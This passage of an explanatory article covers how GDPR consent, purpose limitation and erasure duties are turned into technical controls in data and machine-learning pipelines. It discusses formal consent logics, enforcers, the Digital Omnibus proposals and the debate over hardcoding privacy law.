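# Turning privacy law into technical controls: consent, purpose and personal data rights in data and machine-learning pipelines

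## What the law asks for and what software can check

Data protection law governs when and for what purposes organisations may use information about people, and what those people may demand of the organisations. In large organisations, software does almost all the work of collecting, copying and combining this information and training models on it. A rule that exists only in a policy document cannot stop an automated job from breaking it, so engineers try to build the rules into the software. They call it enforcement when a program blocks or forces an action so that a rule holds. This differs from regulatory action, which means investigations, orders and fines by public authorities.

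Most of this engineering is done to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It also applies to organisations outside the Union that sell to people there or track their behaviour. Fines for the more serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

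### Personal data, legal basis and consent

Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. "Identifiable" is broad, so a browsing history that a shop stores under a random number is still personal data if the shop can link the number to an account. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor acts on the controller's instructions, as a cloud provider does when it stores a shop's tables. The controller has most of the duties, including showing that it complies.

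Every use needs a legal basis, a ground in law that permits it. Article 6(1) lists six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person, if the use is necessary for it
- a legal obligation
- somebody's vital interests
- a public task
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests and rights override them

Under the GDPR, a legal basis covers using personal data for a specific purpose, not the data itself. This is awkward for engineers because ordinary database permissions control which accounts can open which tables, whatever the purpose. An analyst may lawfully read a row to trace a parcel, then break the law by reading the same row to build an advertising segment.

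Article 4(11) sets four conditions on consent. It must be freely given, so the person can refuse without suffering for it. Under Article 7(4), if a shop refuses a sale unless the customer agrees to data processing the sale does not need, it will struggle to rely on that agreement. Consent must also be specific to a purpose. It must be informed, which means the person knows at least who the controller is and what it wants the data for. And it must be unambiguous, given by a statement or a clear act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Article 7 adds that the controller must be able to prove the consent, and that people may withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it. Processing that was lawful before the withdrawal stays lawful.

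Software can check some of these conditions better than others. It can keep a consent record, which stores who agreed to what, when, under which notice, and whether they have withdrawn. It can also detect that a box was ticked by default. It cannot determine whether a customer shown forty screens of text was informed, or whether an employee felt free to refuse their boss. Lawyers call terms like "informed" and "free" open-textured, because applying them takes judgement in each case.

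### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), controllers must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The principle allows some new purposes. Where the new use rests neither on consent nor on a specific law, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider the link between the old and new purposes; the context of collection, including the controller's relationship with the person; the nature of the data (health data calls for more caution than shoe sizes); the possible consequences; and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. A shop could probably use delivery addresses to decide where to put a second depot, but it almost certainly could not sell them to an insurer. For cases in between,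 the article gives no weights or threshold, and its list of factors is open-ended, so it provides no formula that software could apply.

Some critics hold that purpose limitation cannot survive machine learning. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova wrote that big data needs the same data "reused for different purposes over and over again", and Moerel and Prins wrote that the principle would have to be abandoned. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), by the computer scientist Asia Biega and the lawyer Michèle Finck, collects these arguments. Biega and Finck reply mostly with evidence about data minimisation, the rule in Article 5(1)(c) that controllers may use no more data than the purpose needs. Krause and Horvitz found in 2008 that each additional user attribute improved personalised search less than the one before. Later work found the same diminishing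 returns in translation, language modelling and image recognition. In simulations, Biega and colleagues shuffled search queries and product ratings between user profiles, within limits on lost accuracy, and the personalisation stayed good.

That is decent evidence that many systems hold more data than they need. It is less directly relevant to purpose, since a shop can use a small dataset for a forbidden purpose as easily as a large one. Biega and Finck themselves point out two problems that the averages don't show. Cutting data reduces accuracy more for some users and demographic groups than for others, and a provider that has dropped sensitive attributes finds it harder to check its product for unfairness.

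### Data protection by design

Article 25 requires the controller to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put the principles into effect, both when it plans a system and while the system runs. In choosing these measures, the controller may take account of the state of the art, the cost and the risk. The article also requires data protection by default, which means that unless the person actively changes the default, the system may process only the data each purpose needs, keep it only as long as needed and allow only the access needed.

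Ann Cavoukian developed "privacy by design" in the 1990s and continued to develop it as Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, eventually setting it out as seven principles. They include privacy as the default setting, privacy as part of the design from the start, protection over the whole life of the data, and the more contestable claim that privacy need not reduce functionality. The world's privacy commissioners endorsed the approach at their 2010 conference in Jerusalem, and Article 25 of the GDPR later made a version of it binding. Cavoukian's principles are aims, and neither they nor Article 25 specifies what an engineer should check before a training job opens a table.

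### What people may demand

The GDPR also gives data subjects rights they can exercise on request. They can get a copy of their data and learn why it is processed, who receives it and how long it will be stored (Article 15), have wrong data corrected (Article 16), and have data erased in certain cases, such as when they have withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains (Article 17). Exceptions to erasure include legal duties to keep records and legal claims. The controller normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

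The right to object, in Article 21, applies where the controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task. The person gives reasons from their own situation, and the controller must stop processing the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override them. A person can object to direct marketing without giving reasons, and the controller must then stop whatever its grounds. Only objections to direct marketing are well suited to automation, because the objection alone decides the outcome.

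### Opt-in and opt-out

Where the GDPR requires consent, an organization may not process personal data until the person agrees. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which voters amended in 2020, mostly relies on opt-outs instead. A business covered by the act may collect and use personal information if it gives notice and keeps the use reasonably necessary and proportionate. Consumers may then tell it to stop selling the information or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different sites, and may limit its use of sensitive data. The business needs prior consent to sell the data of children under 16. It must also accept an opt-out sent as a consent signal, a machine-readable message that carries a person's choice from one system to another, for instance from the browser.

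Opt-in and opt-out rules require a program to do different things when it finds no record. Under opt-in, the program treats a missing record as a no, so if the system loses a customer's yes, the customer misses some recommendations. Under opt-out, it treats a missing record as a yes, so losing a customer's opt-out request leads to an unlawful sale of their data. A lost withdrawal does the same harm under either regime. The GDPR does not always require opt-in. It also allows processing based on legitimate interests, combined with a right to object, which works much like an opt-out and is the central issue in the current dispute over AI training.

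### A shop, a customer and six stages

A hypothetical shop has an app that records what customers look at and what they order. The shop uses these records for three purposes. Delivery relies on the contract, because the shop needs to know which items the customer chose and which pick-up point. Recommendations on the home screen rely on consent, and training the model that ranks them relies on a separate consent. A customer, Ana, places an order in March, agrees to recommendations and declines training. In May she withdraws her consent to recommendations.

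Data of this kind usually passes through six stages.

1. *Collection.* The app sends an event for each page: customer number, product, time. It may stamp the event with the customer's consents, or leave later programs to look them up. A stamp shows what Ana had agreed to in March. After May it is out of date.
2. *Message queue.* A buffer takes in events and lets several programs read them at their own pace, often keeping them for days. The delivery system and the recommendation system may both read the same stream, though they have different legal bases.
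3. *Warehouse.* A large database holds the history for analysis, and analysts join and copy its tables. Here a label helps, a tag on a dataset, column or record that says which restrictions apply to it. If the copy does not carry the label along, the restriction is gone in practice.
4. *Features.* Programs compute inputs for models, such as the share of Ana's visits in the last thirty days that went to running shoes. Ana never typed this number in, and it is still Ana's personal data.
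5. *Training.* A job reads the features of many customers and adjusts the model's parameters to predict what they click.
6. *Deployed model.* The finished model takes one customer's current features and returns a ranked list of products.

Between March and May, the shop is allowed to feed Ana's features into the deployed model but not to use them for training. Ana therefore gets recommendations from a model trained on other people's data. A system that stores a single yes-or-no field called "personalisation" cannot represent this distinction, so it will either train on Ana's data or deny her the recommendations.

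The withdrawal in May is harder to handle. The app cannot stop sending all events, because delivery still needs some of them, and events from just before the withdrawal may still be in the queue. The shop has to stop computing Ana's recommendation features and delete the data it held only because she had consented, but it keeps the order lines for the contract and the tax office. To find everything affected, it needs data lineage, a graph of which datasets, features and models derive from which others. To prevent another leak, it needs information flow control, which checks where data and anything derived from it may go, as well as who may open it. If some job in April ignored the refusal and trained on Ana's history anyway, the shop also faces machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if given data had not been in its training set.

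Even complete lineage leaves some cases undecided. Suppose the shop keeps a table of product pairs that customers looked at together, and Ana's visits have raised a few of the counts by one. The shop has to decide whether building that table is part of recommending, which Ana agreed to, or training, which she refused. It also has to decide whether a count drawn from a hundred thousand customers still needs the label that Ana's own history carries. Approving the label's removal is called reclassification. A program can apply the shop's decisions and record who approved them, but a person has to supply the reasons.

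The table below sets the main duties beside the controls that engineers usually build for them.

| Legal duty | Usual technical counterpart | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A legal basis for each use (Article 6) | Each job declares its purpose and basis, and does not start without them | Whether the basis holds: does delivery need the whole browsing history, or only the basket? |
| Valid consent (Articles 4(11) and 7) | Consent record with purpose, time and version of the notice; a look-up before each read | Whether the person was free to refuse and understood the notice |
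| Withdrawal as easy as consent (Article 7(3)) | A switch on the same screen; a message to every system that uses the data | What counts as equally easy; how long the message may take |
| Purpose limitation (Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4)) | Purpose labels; information flow control along the lineage graph | Whether a new purpose is compatible; when reclassification is justified |
| Data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)) | Column filters, expiry dates, removal of features that add little | How much accuracy a purpose needs, and for which users |
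| Protection by design and default (Article 25) | Optional uses switched off at first; checks before new code goes live | Which measures are appropriate, given cost and risk |
| Access (Article 15) | A search for one person's identifiers across all stores, then an export | Which inferences relate to the person; what to withhold to protect others |
| Correction (Article 16) | A change at the source, then recomputation of derived data | Whether a prediction about someone can be inaccurate, and by what standard |
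| Erasure (Article 17) | A deletion job that follows lineage; retraining or unlearning | Whether an exception applies; whether a model still contains the data |
| Objection (Article 21) | A flag that keeps the person's data out of a use | Whether the controller's grounds override the person's |

The entries in the middle column vary in how hard they are to build. A look-up before each read is routine work, while lineage across thousands of tables is a large project. The limits in the right-hand column are not all permanent. Biega and Finck attribute much of the trouble to missing guidance for practitioners and to open research problems in measuring what the law describes, and they cite some progress on minimisation. For example, Shanmugam and colleagues use a model's predicted performance curve to decide when to stop collecting data. Their method turns "necessary" into a number, but someone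 must first decide how much extra accuracy would justify collecting another month of Ana's browsing data.

### The Digital Omnibus

These duties may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive (the source of the cookie rules) and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. The part about deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the data part is not yet law. The member states, meeting as the Council, agreed their negotiating position on it on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament has yet to agree its own position, and the GDPR stands as described above until the two institutions settle on a common text.

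The central provision for machine learning is a new article, numbered 88c in the Commission's draft and 88bis in the Council's. It would let controllers process personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that many AI companies already rely on this basis, on disputed legal ground, and that the article would write the practice into law. The Council's draft keeps the right to object. Health data and other sensitive categories may appear in training data only incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

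The Council changed its position. A draft of 15 April, obtained by Agence Europe (2026), explicitly opposed the article. This was stricter than the position of the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which in February had supported the article on condition that it came with safeguards. By early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) was reporting in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the permission looked set to pass.

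On cookies, by contrast, the Council cut back the Commission's plan. The Commission wanted to require websites to honour a choice that users set once in their browser, and to require large browser makers to offer such a setting after four years. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), this was the only part of the package that civil society groups welcomed. Germany and France opposed it, warning that it would harm the European economy, and the Council removed it. Cookie banners stay, but with more exemptions, including one for a site's own anonymous visitor statistics. Users must be able to refuse with one click, and after a refusal the site may not ask again for the same purpose for four months. The Council also wants to make it easier for organisations to handle "unfounded or excessive" requests from data subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data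 rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

If the invented shop chose to rely on legitimate interests, Article 88bis would make the separate consent to training unnecessary. The training job would still need to check each person's choice, but it could include everyone who has not objected, whereas today it must exclude everyone who has not said yes. Ana, who only left a box empty in March, might well be included.

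noyb, the Vienna privacy organisation that the lawyer Max Schrems founded, calls this "digital expropriation". According to noyb's statement *AI* (2026), the text in effect presumes that an AI company's interest outweighs the individual's, and covers data that people entered decades ago as well as people who never were customers of the company. noyb adds that the Council's safeguards are empty, because the duties they refer to apply anyway. It also expects the gains to go to the American and Chinese companies that already hold the most data.

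How much of this is right depends on what happens to the legitimate-interests balancing test. Cornelißen reads the mandate as keeping the test, since the new article refers to the provision that contains it, so an authority could still rule against a particular training run. noyb expects the test to become a formality. Both could be right if authorities keep weighing each case but treat the new article as a strong hint about the result. On the safeguards, noyb's argument is stronger on the most important point, because Article 21 already gives people a right to object to any processing based on legitimate interests. By Cornelißen's account, the Council would extend that right to AI processing on every other legal basis. That would be new, but it would not help people whose data a company trains on under 88bis, because they already have the right.

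Supporters of the package mainly cite cost and legal certainty. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, as saying the measures "will reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, had recommended the AI article and the exemption for sensitive data that incidentally turns up in training. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, told a privacy congress in November that simplification "does not mean lowering standards or weakening protections". The legal-certainty argument has some force for training, where companies now act on a contested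 reading of the law. The €5 billion estimate covers the whole package and does not isolate the effect of this article.

On 19 November, a year after the proposal, a coalition of civil society groups, consumer associations, trade unions, academics and companies wrote that the changes would unsettle established concepts and so create more legal uncertainty. The French human rights league (LDH) also signed the letter and published it in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council position, although noyb's statement lists Germany as supporting it. Germany's complaints included weak protection for trade secrets and the lack of a prior impact assessment.

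Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). McGrath hopes to see a position in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, expects the talks to run past the February date that most accounts give. In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks had paused after a split inside the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group.

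## Legal text as formal rules

Turning a legal provision into a rule that software can apply requires choosing events that a program can record, such as a job reading a column or a customer pressing a button, and then specifying which sequences of those events are lawful. Researchers did this for American privacy law well before the GDPR.

In 2006 Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Helen Nissenbaum published a logic for contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Patients expect a doctor to pass their test results to a specialist, but not to their employer. An event in this logic is a message from one party to another about some person, and the parties have roles, such as doctor or bank. Positive norms permit a message under some condition, while negative norms state conditions that every message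 of a certain kind must meet. A lawful message must satisfy at least one positive norm and all the negative ones. The logic is temporal, so the conditions may refer to earlier or later messages. For example, under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the US law on financial privacy, a bank may generally pass a customer's details to an unaffiliated company only if it has told the customer beforehand and the customer has not opted out.

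In 2010 Henry DeYoung and colleagues formalised the parts of that act, and of the US health privacy law HIPAA, that set operational requirements for systems. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić note in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) that this work follows the legal text unusually closely. It did not deal with enforcement, however. An auditor can use such formulas to sort past disclosures into lawful and unlawful ones, but the formulas alone cannot prevent future unlawful disclosures.

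### Observing, suppressing and causing

Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, computer scientists at ETH Zürich, add a program called an enforcer, which runs beside the system it supervises. The system reports events to the enforcer, which logs them with their times. An event type is observable if the system reports it, suppressable if the enforcer can stop it, and causable if the enforcer can make it happen, for instance through an interface that deletes a given record. For an event to be suppressable, the system usually has to ask permission and wait for the answer. A policy is the set of all logs that count as legal.

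A policy is enforceable if some enforcer can ensure that the system's log always complies with it. Whether such an enforcer exists depends on which forbidden events it can suppress and which required events it can cause. If the system can violate the policy in a way the enforcer cannot prevent by either means, the enforcer can only record the violation. An enforcer that blocked all processing would satisfy most consent rules, so Hublet and colleagues also define a stricter property, transparent enforceability, which also requires the enforcer to intervene only when the policy would otherwise be violated.

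Their introductory example is a rule that some consent must come before every use of personal data. That is too weak for Ana, the customer of the invented shop, who agreed to recommendations in March and withdrew in May. Her consent stays in the log for ever, so the rule would still permit recommendations in June. A better rule uses the operator "since". Write *p* for the person, *d* for the data and *u* for the purpose:

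```
ALWAYS, for all p, d, u:
  use(p, d, u)  IMPLIES  (NOT withdraw(p, u)) SINCE consent(p, u)
```

The part after IMPLIES is true if the log contains this person's consent to this purpose and no later withdrawal of it, up to and including the present moment. The following example applies the rule to a short log.

| Step | Date | Event | Consent with no later withdrawal? | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
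| 1 | 2 March | use(Ana, clicks, recommend) | No, there is no consent yet | Suppresses the use |
| 2 | 5 March | consent(Ana, recommend) | | Records it |
| 3 | 6 March | use(Ana, clicks, recommend) | Yes, step 2 | Allows the use |
| 4 | 6 March | use(Ana, clicks, train) | No, step 2 was for another purpose | Suppresses the use |
| 5 | 4 May | withdraw(Ana, recommend) | | Records it |
| 6 | 5 May | use(Ana, clicks, recommend) | No, step 5 came after step 2 | Suppresses the use |

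The enforcer can keep one bit for each customer and purpose instead of rereading the log each time. A consent sets the bit, a withdrawal clears it, and the enforcer checks it before each use. If a consent and a withdrawal carry the same timestamp, the consent takes precedence under the usual definition of "since", because only a later withdrawal cancels it. A controller who wants the withdrawal to take precedence has to write that into the formula.

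Dropping the use from the log, dropping the withdrawal, or inserting a new consent would each make step 6 lawful. An honest shop can only drop the use, because only Ana can decide to give or withdraw consent. The logic does not capture this difference, so the engineer has to declare that uses are suppressable and that consents and withdrawals are only observable. If the engineer mistakenly marked consent as causable, the rule would still count as enforceable, and the enforcer could comply by forging Ana's consent.

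### A duty with a deadline

Suppression is no help with erasure, where the violation consists in nothing happening. Suppose that Ana also asks the shop on 4 May to erase her clicks, and that the shop allows itself thirty days:

```
ALWAYS, for all p, d:
  (request_erasure(p, d) AND NOT exempt(p, d))
    IMPLIES  EVENTUALLY within 30 days  erase(p, d)
```

If the shop's own deletion job erases the clicks on 20 May, the enforcer has nothing to do. If the log still shows no erasure on 3 June, the enforcer must cause one. It must be able to do so without a triggering event, since the system may report none that day. Hublet and colleagues' model lets the enforcer issue commands on its own as well as in response to events. The rule needs a deadline because, without one, the erasure could always happen later, and no finite log could violate the rule.

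The formula contains two decisions that the law leaves open: the deadline for erasure and which records are exempt. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline, and the one-month limit in Article 12 is for telling the person what the controller has done about the request.

### Article 7(1), line by line

Hublet and colleagues built on DAPRECO, a knowledge base of formulas by Robaldo and colleagues, who claim that it covers most of the GDPR. They automatically converted 966 of its formulas into metric first-order temporal logic, the logic used above. "Metric" means that formulas can specify lengths of time, and "first-order" means that they can refer to all customers or all purposes at once. They then reworked the formulas for Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17 by hand.

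Their worked example is Article 7(1), under which a controller that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate it. The converted DAPRECO formula based processing on a purpose and had consent authorise that purpose, whereas the law bases the processing itself on consent. More seriously, the formula placed consent and processing at the same moment, so the duty to prove consent arose only if the person agreed at the instant of processing. Almost all processing happens later, so a controller that had kept no proof of consent would nearly always have satisfied the formula. Adding the operator "once" in front of the consent event fixed this.

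Legal experts had reviewed this provision during DAPRECO's validation. Hublet and colleagues think the experts missed the error because nobody had documented what the events meant and because the original notation made references to time hard to read. They found similar problems elsewhere, with unclear event meanings, incorrect handling of time, and variables that had no effect.

The corrected formula passes WhyEnf, their tool for deciding whether a policy is enforceable. This result assumes that processing waits for the enforcer's approval, and that the system truthfully reports the legal basis, the purpose, the consents it has received, who acts for whom, and whether the controller can demonstrate the consent. The last item is a strange thing for a system to report, because a regulator and a company would argue about whether a stored click proves consent. No lawyer took part in this case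 study either, so the corrected formula has had less legal review than the faulty one.

### Consent as a class of permitted operations

The EU-funded SPECIAL project took a different approach, in which time matters less and categories matter more. Bonatti, Kirrane and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Understandable Policies and GDPR Compliance Checking*, describe a consent by five properties: the purpose, the data, the kind of processing, the recipients, and the storage, which covers both place and duration. Each value comes from a shared vocabulary arranged as a hierarchy. A consent then stands for a class, namely all the operations that fit its description. A description of what the controller does is a class too, and it complies if it lies wholly inside the consent:

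```
planned operations  ⊑  consent 1  ⊔  consent 2
```

The symbol ⊑ means "is a subclass of" and ⊔ joins two classes. In one example, a company called BeFit sells a fitness tracker, and a customer lets BeFit analyse biometric data to send fitness recommendations. BeFit wants to compute the customer's average heart rate for that purpose. The vocabulary lists heart rate under biometric data and averaging under analytics, so the compliance check succeeds. The customer separately lets BeFit share location data with friends and store it for between one and five years. A plan to store it for six years would fail the check because that duration is outside the permitted range.

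The hierarchy therefore functions as a legal document. If someone at Ana's shop files "training the ranking model" under "recommendation", her consent to recommendations will also cover the training she refused, and a check that works correctly will report the training as covered.

SPECIAL also compares a controller's plans with parts of the GDPR. Bonatti and colleagues give the example of a plan to collect people's religion on the basis of ordinary consent under Article 6. The plan fails because religion is sensitive data and needs a basis from the separate list in Article 9. The same plan would pass if it collected location instead. The check can catch contradictions of this sort, but it does not verify the entries themselves. A human expert picks the legal basis, and a human remains responsible for the assertion that the controller respects people's rights. Bonatti and colleagues say that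 nobody can fully axiomatise the GDPR, because it uses so many subjective terms.

The language's narrow scope allows fast checks. The project's checker, written in Java and running without parallel processing, took 150 microseconds per check on test cases from one pilot and 190 on those from another. A general-purpose reasoner took more than twenty times as long. The project's checker can therefore run about 6,000 checks a second, or 40% of what a telecom provider would need if its base stations produced 15,000 location events a second. Because each check is independent of the others, adding machines could close the gap. Comparing two policies in SPECIAL's language is always decidable, which means that the program is certain to finish with an answer, whereas in languages built on general rules the comparison is undecidable, or at best intractable.

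Two organisations need the same terms to compare their policies. SPECIAL helped to start a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) that maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a hierarchy of purposes, data categories, kinds of processing and legal bases. ISO/IEC TS 27560, a technical specification from 2023, covers which fields a consent record should have and how to give the person a copy as a receipt. Ana's shop could use the vocabulary to describe what she agreed to and store that description in such a record.

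### Consent that changes

Companies revise their privacy policies as their products change. Robol, Breaux and colleagues, in *Consent Verification Monitoring* (2023), found that the navigation app Waze revised its policy up to three or four times a year between 2011 and 2018. Their framework treats collecting data and later accessing it as separate events, each with its own time, which makes explicit a choice that the "since" formula does not show. A person can grant or withdraw consent retroactively, which affects data the company already holds, or non-retroactively, which affects only data it collects from then on.

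At step 3 in the log above, the formula lets the shop use clicks from before 5 March, so it treats the consent as retroactive. To exclude those clicks, the shop would need a further condition, that consent was also in force at the moment of collection:

```
use(p, d, u)  IMPLIES
  ONCE (collect(p, d) AND ((NOT withdraw(p, u)) SINCE consent(p, u)))
```

The formula also treats the withdrawal as retroactive, since after 4 May it blocks the use of all of Ana's clicks, old and new. Robol and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring only non-retroactive withdrawal, which lets a company go on processing data it collected before the withdrawal. They describe retroactive withdrawal as an optional extra protection. Their reading is hard to reconcile with the text. Under Article 7(3), a withdrawal does not make *earlier processing* unlawful, but using old clicks in June is new processing and needs a legal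 basis at that time. If there is none, Article 17 gives Ana a right to have the clicks erased. Their framework can express either reading, but a shop that adopted the non-retroactive one would pass verification for processing that a regulator could well find unlawful.

The framework is better at keeping track of consents. Suppose an app has always recorded "location", meaning the phone's position in the mobile network, and now wants to add positions from Bluetooth beacons. If it simply widened the old term, existing consents would extend to beacon data without users having agreed to it. Robol and colleagues instead create a broader class, put the old term and the Bluetooth term beneath it, and leave past consents and withdrawals attached to the old term. The framework also handles overlapping consents. If a user agrees to real-time location and separately to driving routes, then withdraws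 the first consent, the second still stands. This is logically sound but may well surprise the user.

Anyone who uses the framework has to phrase queries carefully. Its logic does not treat an unknown fact as false, so a "yes" guarantees only that consent covers *some part* of the request. A query about location in general may return "yes" even if the user has agreed only to Bluetooth positions. SPECIAL's subclass test avoids this because it requires every operation in the plan to fall inside the consent.

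In *Data Protection by Design Tool for Automated GDPR Compliance Verification*, Chhetri, Kurteva and colleagues (2022) worked with insurance and smart-city cases. They describe how a consent chain breaks when insured property is transferred to a new owner. The record still shows a valid consent, but it comes from the previous owner. Their tool checks for such breaks and helps obtain a new consent.

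### What model checking has proved

A model checker explores every state that a small model of a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. In *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent*, Pardo and Le Métayer (2024) modelled consent in TLA+, a specification language used by engineers at Amazon and Microsoft, and proved two properties. The first is that a controller always holds an item of data under a policy at least as restrictive as the one its owner set. The second is that before a controller receives an item, the owner must have received a policy from that controller covering that type of data.

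They then modelled two designs in more detail and showed that both inherit these properties. In one, a browser compares a website's policy with the user's own before it releases a cookie. The other is for shopping centres that track phones by Bluetooth, where a phone broadcasts its identifier before anyone can ask for consent. The controllers post their policies in a public repository, and the phone downloads them in advance. It then broadcasts its owner's permission along with the identifier, and a compliant collector discards any identifier that comes without a matching permission.

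The result is narrower than "verified cookie banners" suggests. The browser design assumes that users have already set a policy, and Pardo and Le Métayer note that this differs from the usual banner, which offers the website's options and waits for a click. The model contains one person, one item of data, two controllers and three policies. Checking it takes less than ten seconds, but the number of states explodes as any of these numbers increases. Pardo and Le Métayer conjecture, but have not proved, that larger systems would behave the same way. They give sensible reasons, such as that consent to one item does not affect consent to another. The second property is only a necessary condition for informed consent. It establishes that a policy reached the person's device, but the person may not have read it.

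A proof of this kind relates one formal object to another, which covers only part of what Hublet and colleagues require of a specification. The specification must be enforceable, the system must be able to report, suppress and cause events as declared, the formulas must capture an acceptable reading of the law, and both lawyers and engineers must be able to understand them. A tool can check only the first of these four requirements. Experts have to check the rest, and they can miss mistakes, as they did with the time error in DAPRECO.

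The second requirement is the easiest for a running system to violate. For example, an analyst might train a model on the shop's nightly copy of its warehouse without going through the enforcer, so no use event enters the log. The log would then satisfy every formula in this section even though the shop had broken the law. Ruling this out requires showing that no path to the data bypasses the enforcer. Analyzing the formula cannot show this, because it depends on how the system is built. Prototypes that run such rules therefore have to provide the guarantee in their architecture.

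### Can privacy law be hardcoded?

Some lawyers think that encoding legal text as formal rules misreads the law. In *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded* (2013), Koops and Leenes asked whether "data protection by design", in the draft of what became Article 25, obliges companies to build legal requirements into their software. They identified five complications and concluded that it should not be read that way. They thought regulators would achieve more by fostering the right mindset in the people who develop and run the systems. Koops had already argued in 2011 that enforcing a norm through technology becomes problematic when the norm is open, fuzzy or dependent on context. The research project COHUBICOL goes further and calls "legal by design" an oxymoron, because it holds that legal norms cannot apply themselves and that people can contest them only because they need interpretation.

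The requirement that consent be "freely given" is a good test of whether legal text can be turned into formal rules. A program can detect whether an online shop makes a purchase conditional on consent by leaving the consent box empty and seeing whether the checkout still works. It cannot so easily tell which processing the service needs, which also matters under Article 7(4) of the GDPR. The article only requires "utmost account" to be taken of such conditions, so even a confirmed case does not formally settle whether consent was freely given. The shop could ban all conditional consent, which would be easy to check and stricter than the law on this point. But this rule would not catch pressure from an employer, which leaves no event in the log.

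"Compatible" is a little easier to formalize. Bonatti and colleagues include a class for compatible purposes in their version of Article 6, but they give no conditions for membership, so a human has to decide which purposes belong. Robol and colleagues provide a test in which an old consent covers a new purpose if the new purpose is a subclass of the old one. This blocks some lawful uses. The shop could probably use its delivery addresses to choose the site of a second depot, but the test rejects this because choosing a site is not a kind of delivery. Companies may reasonably accept that restriction, and Hublet and colleagues mention a stronger condition that guarantees legality as an alternative to a literal translation. But the subclass test does not guarantee legality. If the shop originally asked for consent to "improving our service", almost any new purpose is a subclass of that, and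 the test approves uses for which the consent was never specific enough.

So Koops and Leenes are right about these terms, and none of the formal work above refutes them. However, they are criticizing what they call an extreme interpretation, in which the legal requirements are embedded in the software. Most of those who reply to them give up that goal.

One reply is to formalise only the parts of a rule that a program can settle from recorded facts, and leave the rest to people. In Chhetri and colleagues' project, a legal team translated the regulation into protection goals, then into specific technical measures, and supervised the programming. *Early Lessons Learned in the ENDORSE Project* (Olislaegers, 2012) describes a version of this approach for small companies, from an EU project to build compliance software around a language for privacy rules. Olislaegers agrees that programmers should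 not hardcode open norms, partly because legislators left them open on purpose, and partly because a company remains liable for an interpretation built into its software, even if it doesn't know about it. Instead, the software should guide the choice. When a privacy officer selects "legitimate interest" as the ground for a new policy, a wizard opens with questions drawn from case law, and the officer decides. The officer may not be impartial, however, because they work for the company that wants the data.

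Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (2021), propose keeping thresholds and conditions outside the program code, where users can inspect and change them. This addresses the complaint that code is rigid and opaque well, but the complaint about open terms less well, because somebody must still choose the setting for "compatible".

Schartum (2017), in *Intelligible Data Protection Legislation*, proposes changing the law rather than the software. Schartum argues that vague words such as "freely given" can be useful because they let the law adapt, but that uncertainty about procedure, such as which conditions are alternatives and in what order to assess them, is almost never useful. The GDPR has a lot of this procedural uncertainty. Its rules on consent are scattered over Articles 4, 6, 7 and 8, and Article 6 does not say whether a controller who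 could rely on either consent or a contract may choose freely. Schartum rewrites the consent rules as four short pseudo-code procedures that cover who can consent, who can consent for someone else, what makes a consent valid, and how to collect it. Whether consent was "freely given" remains an input that a person supplies, but the logic around it becomes explicit.

This is persuasive within its limits, and it would have spared DAPRECO's creators some guesswork. The rewriting also shows how much interpretation is involved in a step that seems merely procedural. Schartum reads Article 4 as implying that people must normally be 18 to consent, although its definition of consent mentions no age, and accepts that others may read some provisions differently. The pseudo-code on who can consent lists three age groups joined by OR, and ends with AND and the condition that the person has full legal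 capacity. Schartum's plain-language version applies that condition to everyone. Most programming languages evaluate AND before OR, so a programmer who copied the lines without adding brackets would apply the condition only to the youngest group, aged 13 to 16.

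## Prototype systems tested in the laboratory

Some researchers put the check on Ana's consent in the database or directly in front of it to keep programs from bypassing the check, since every program has to read from there. Others put the check in the programs themselves, because a database has no control over data after it answers a query.

### Purpose stored with each record

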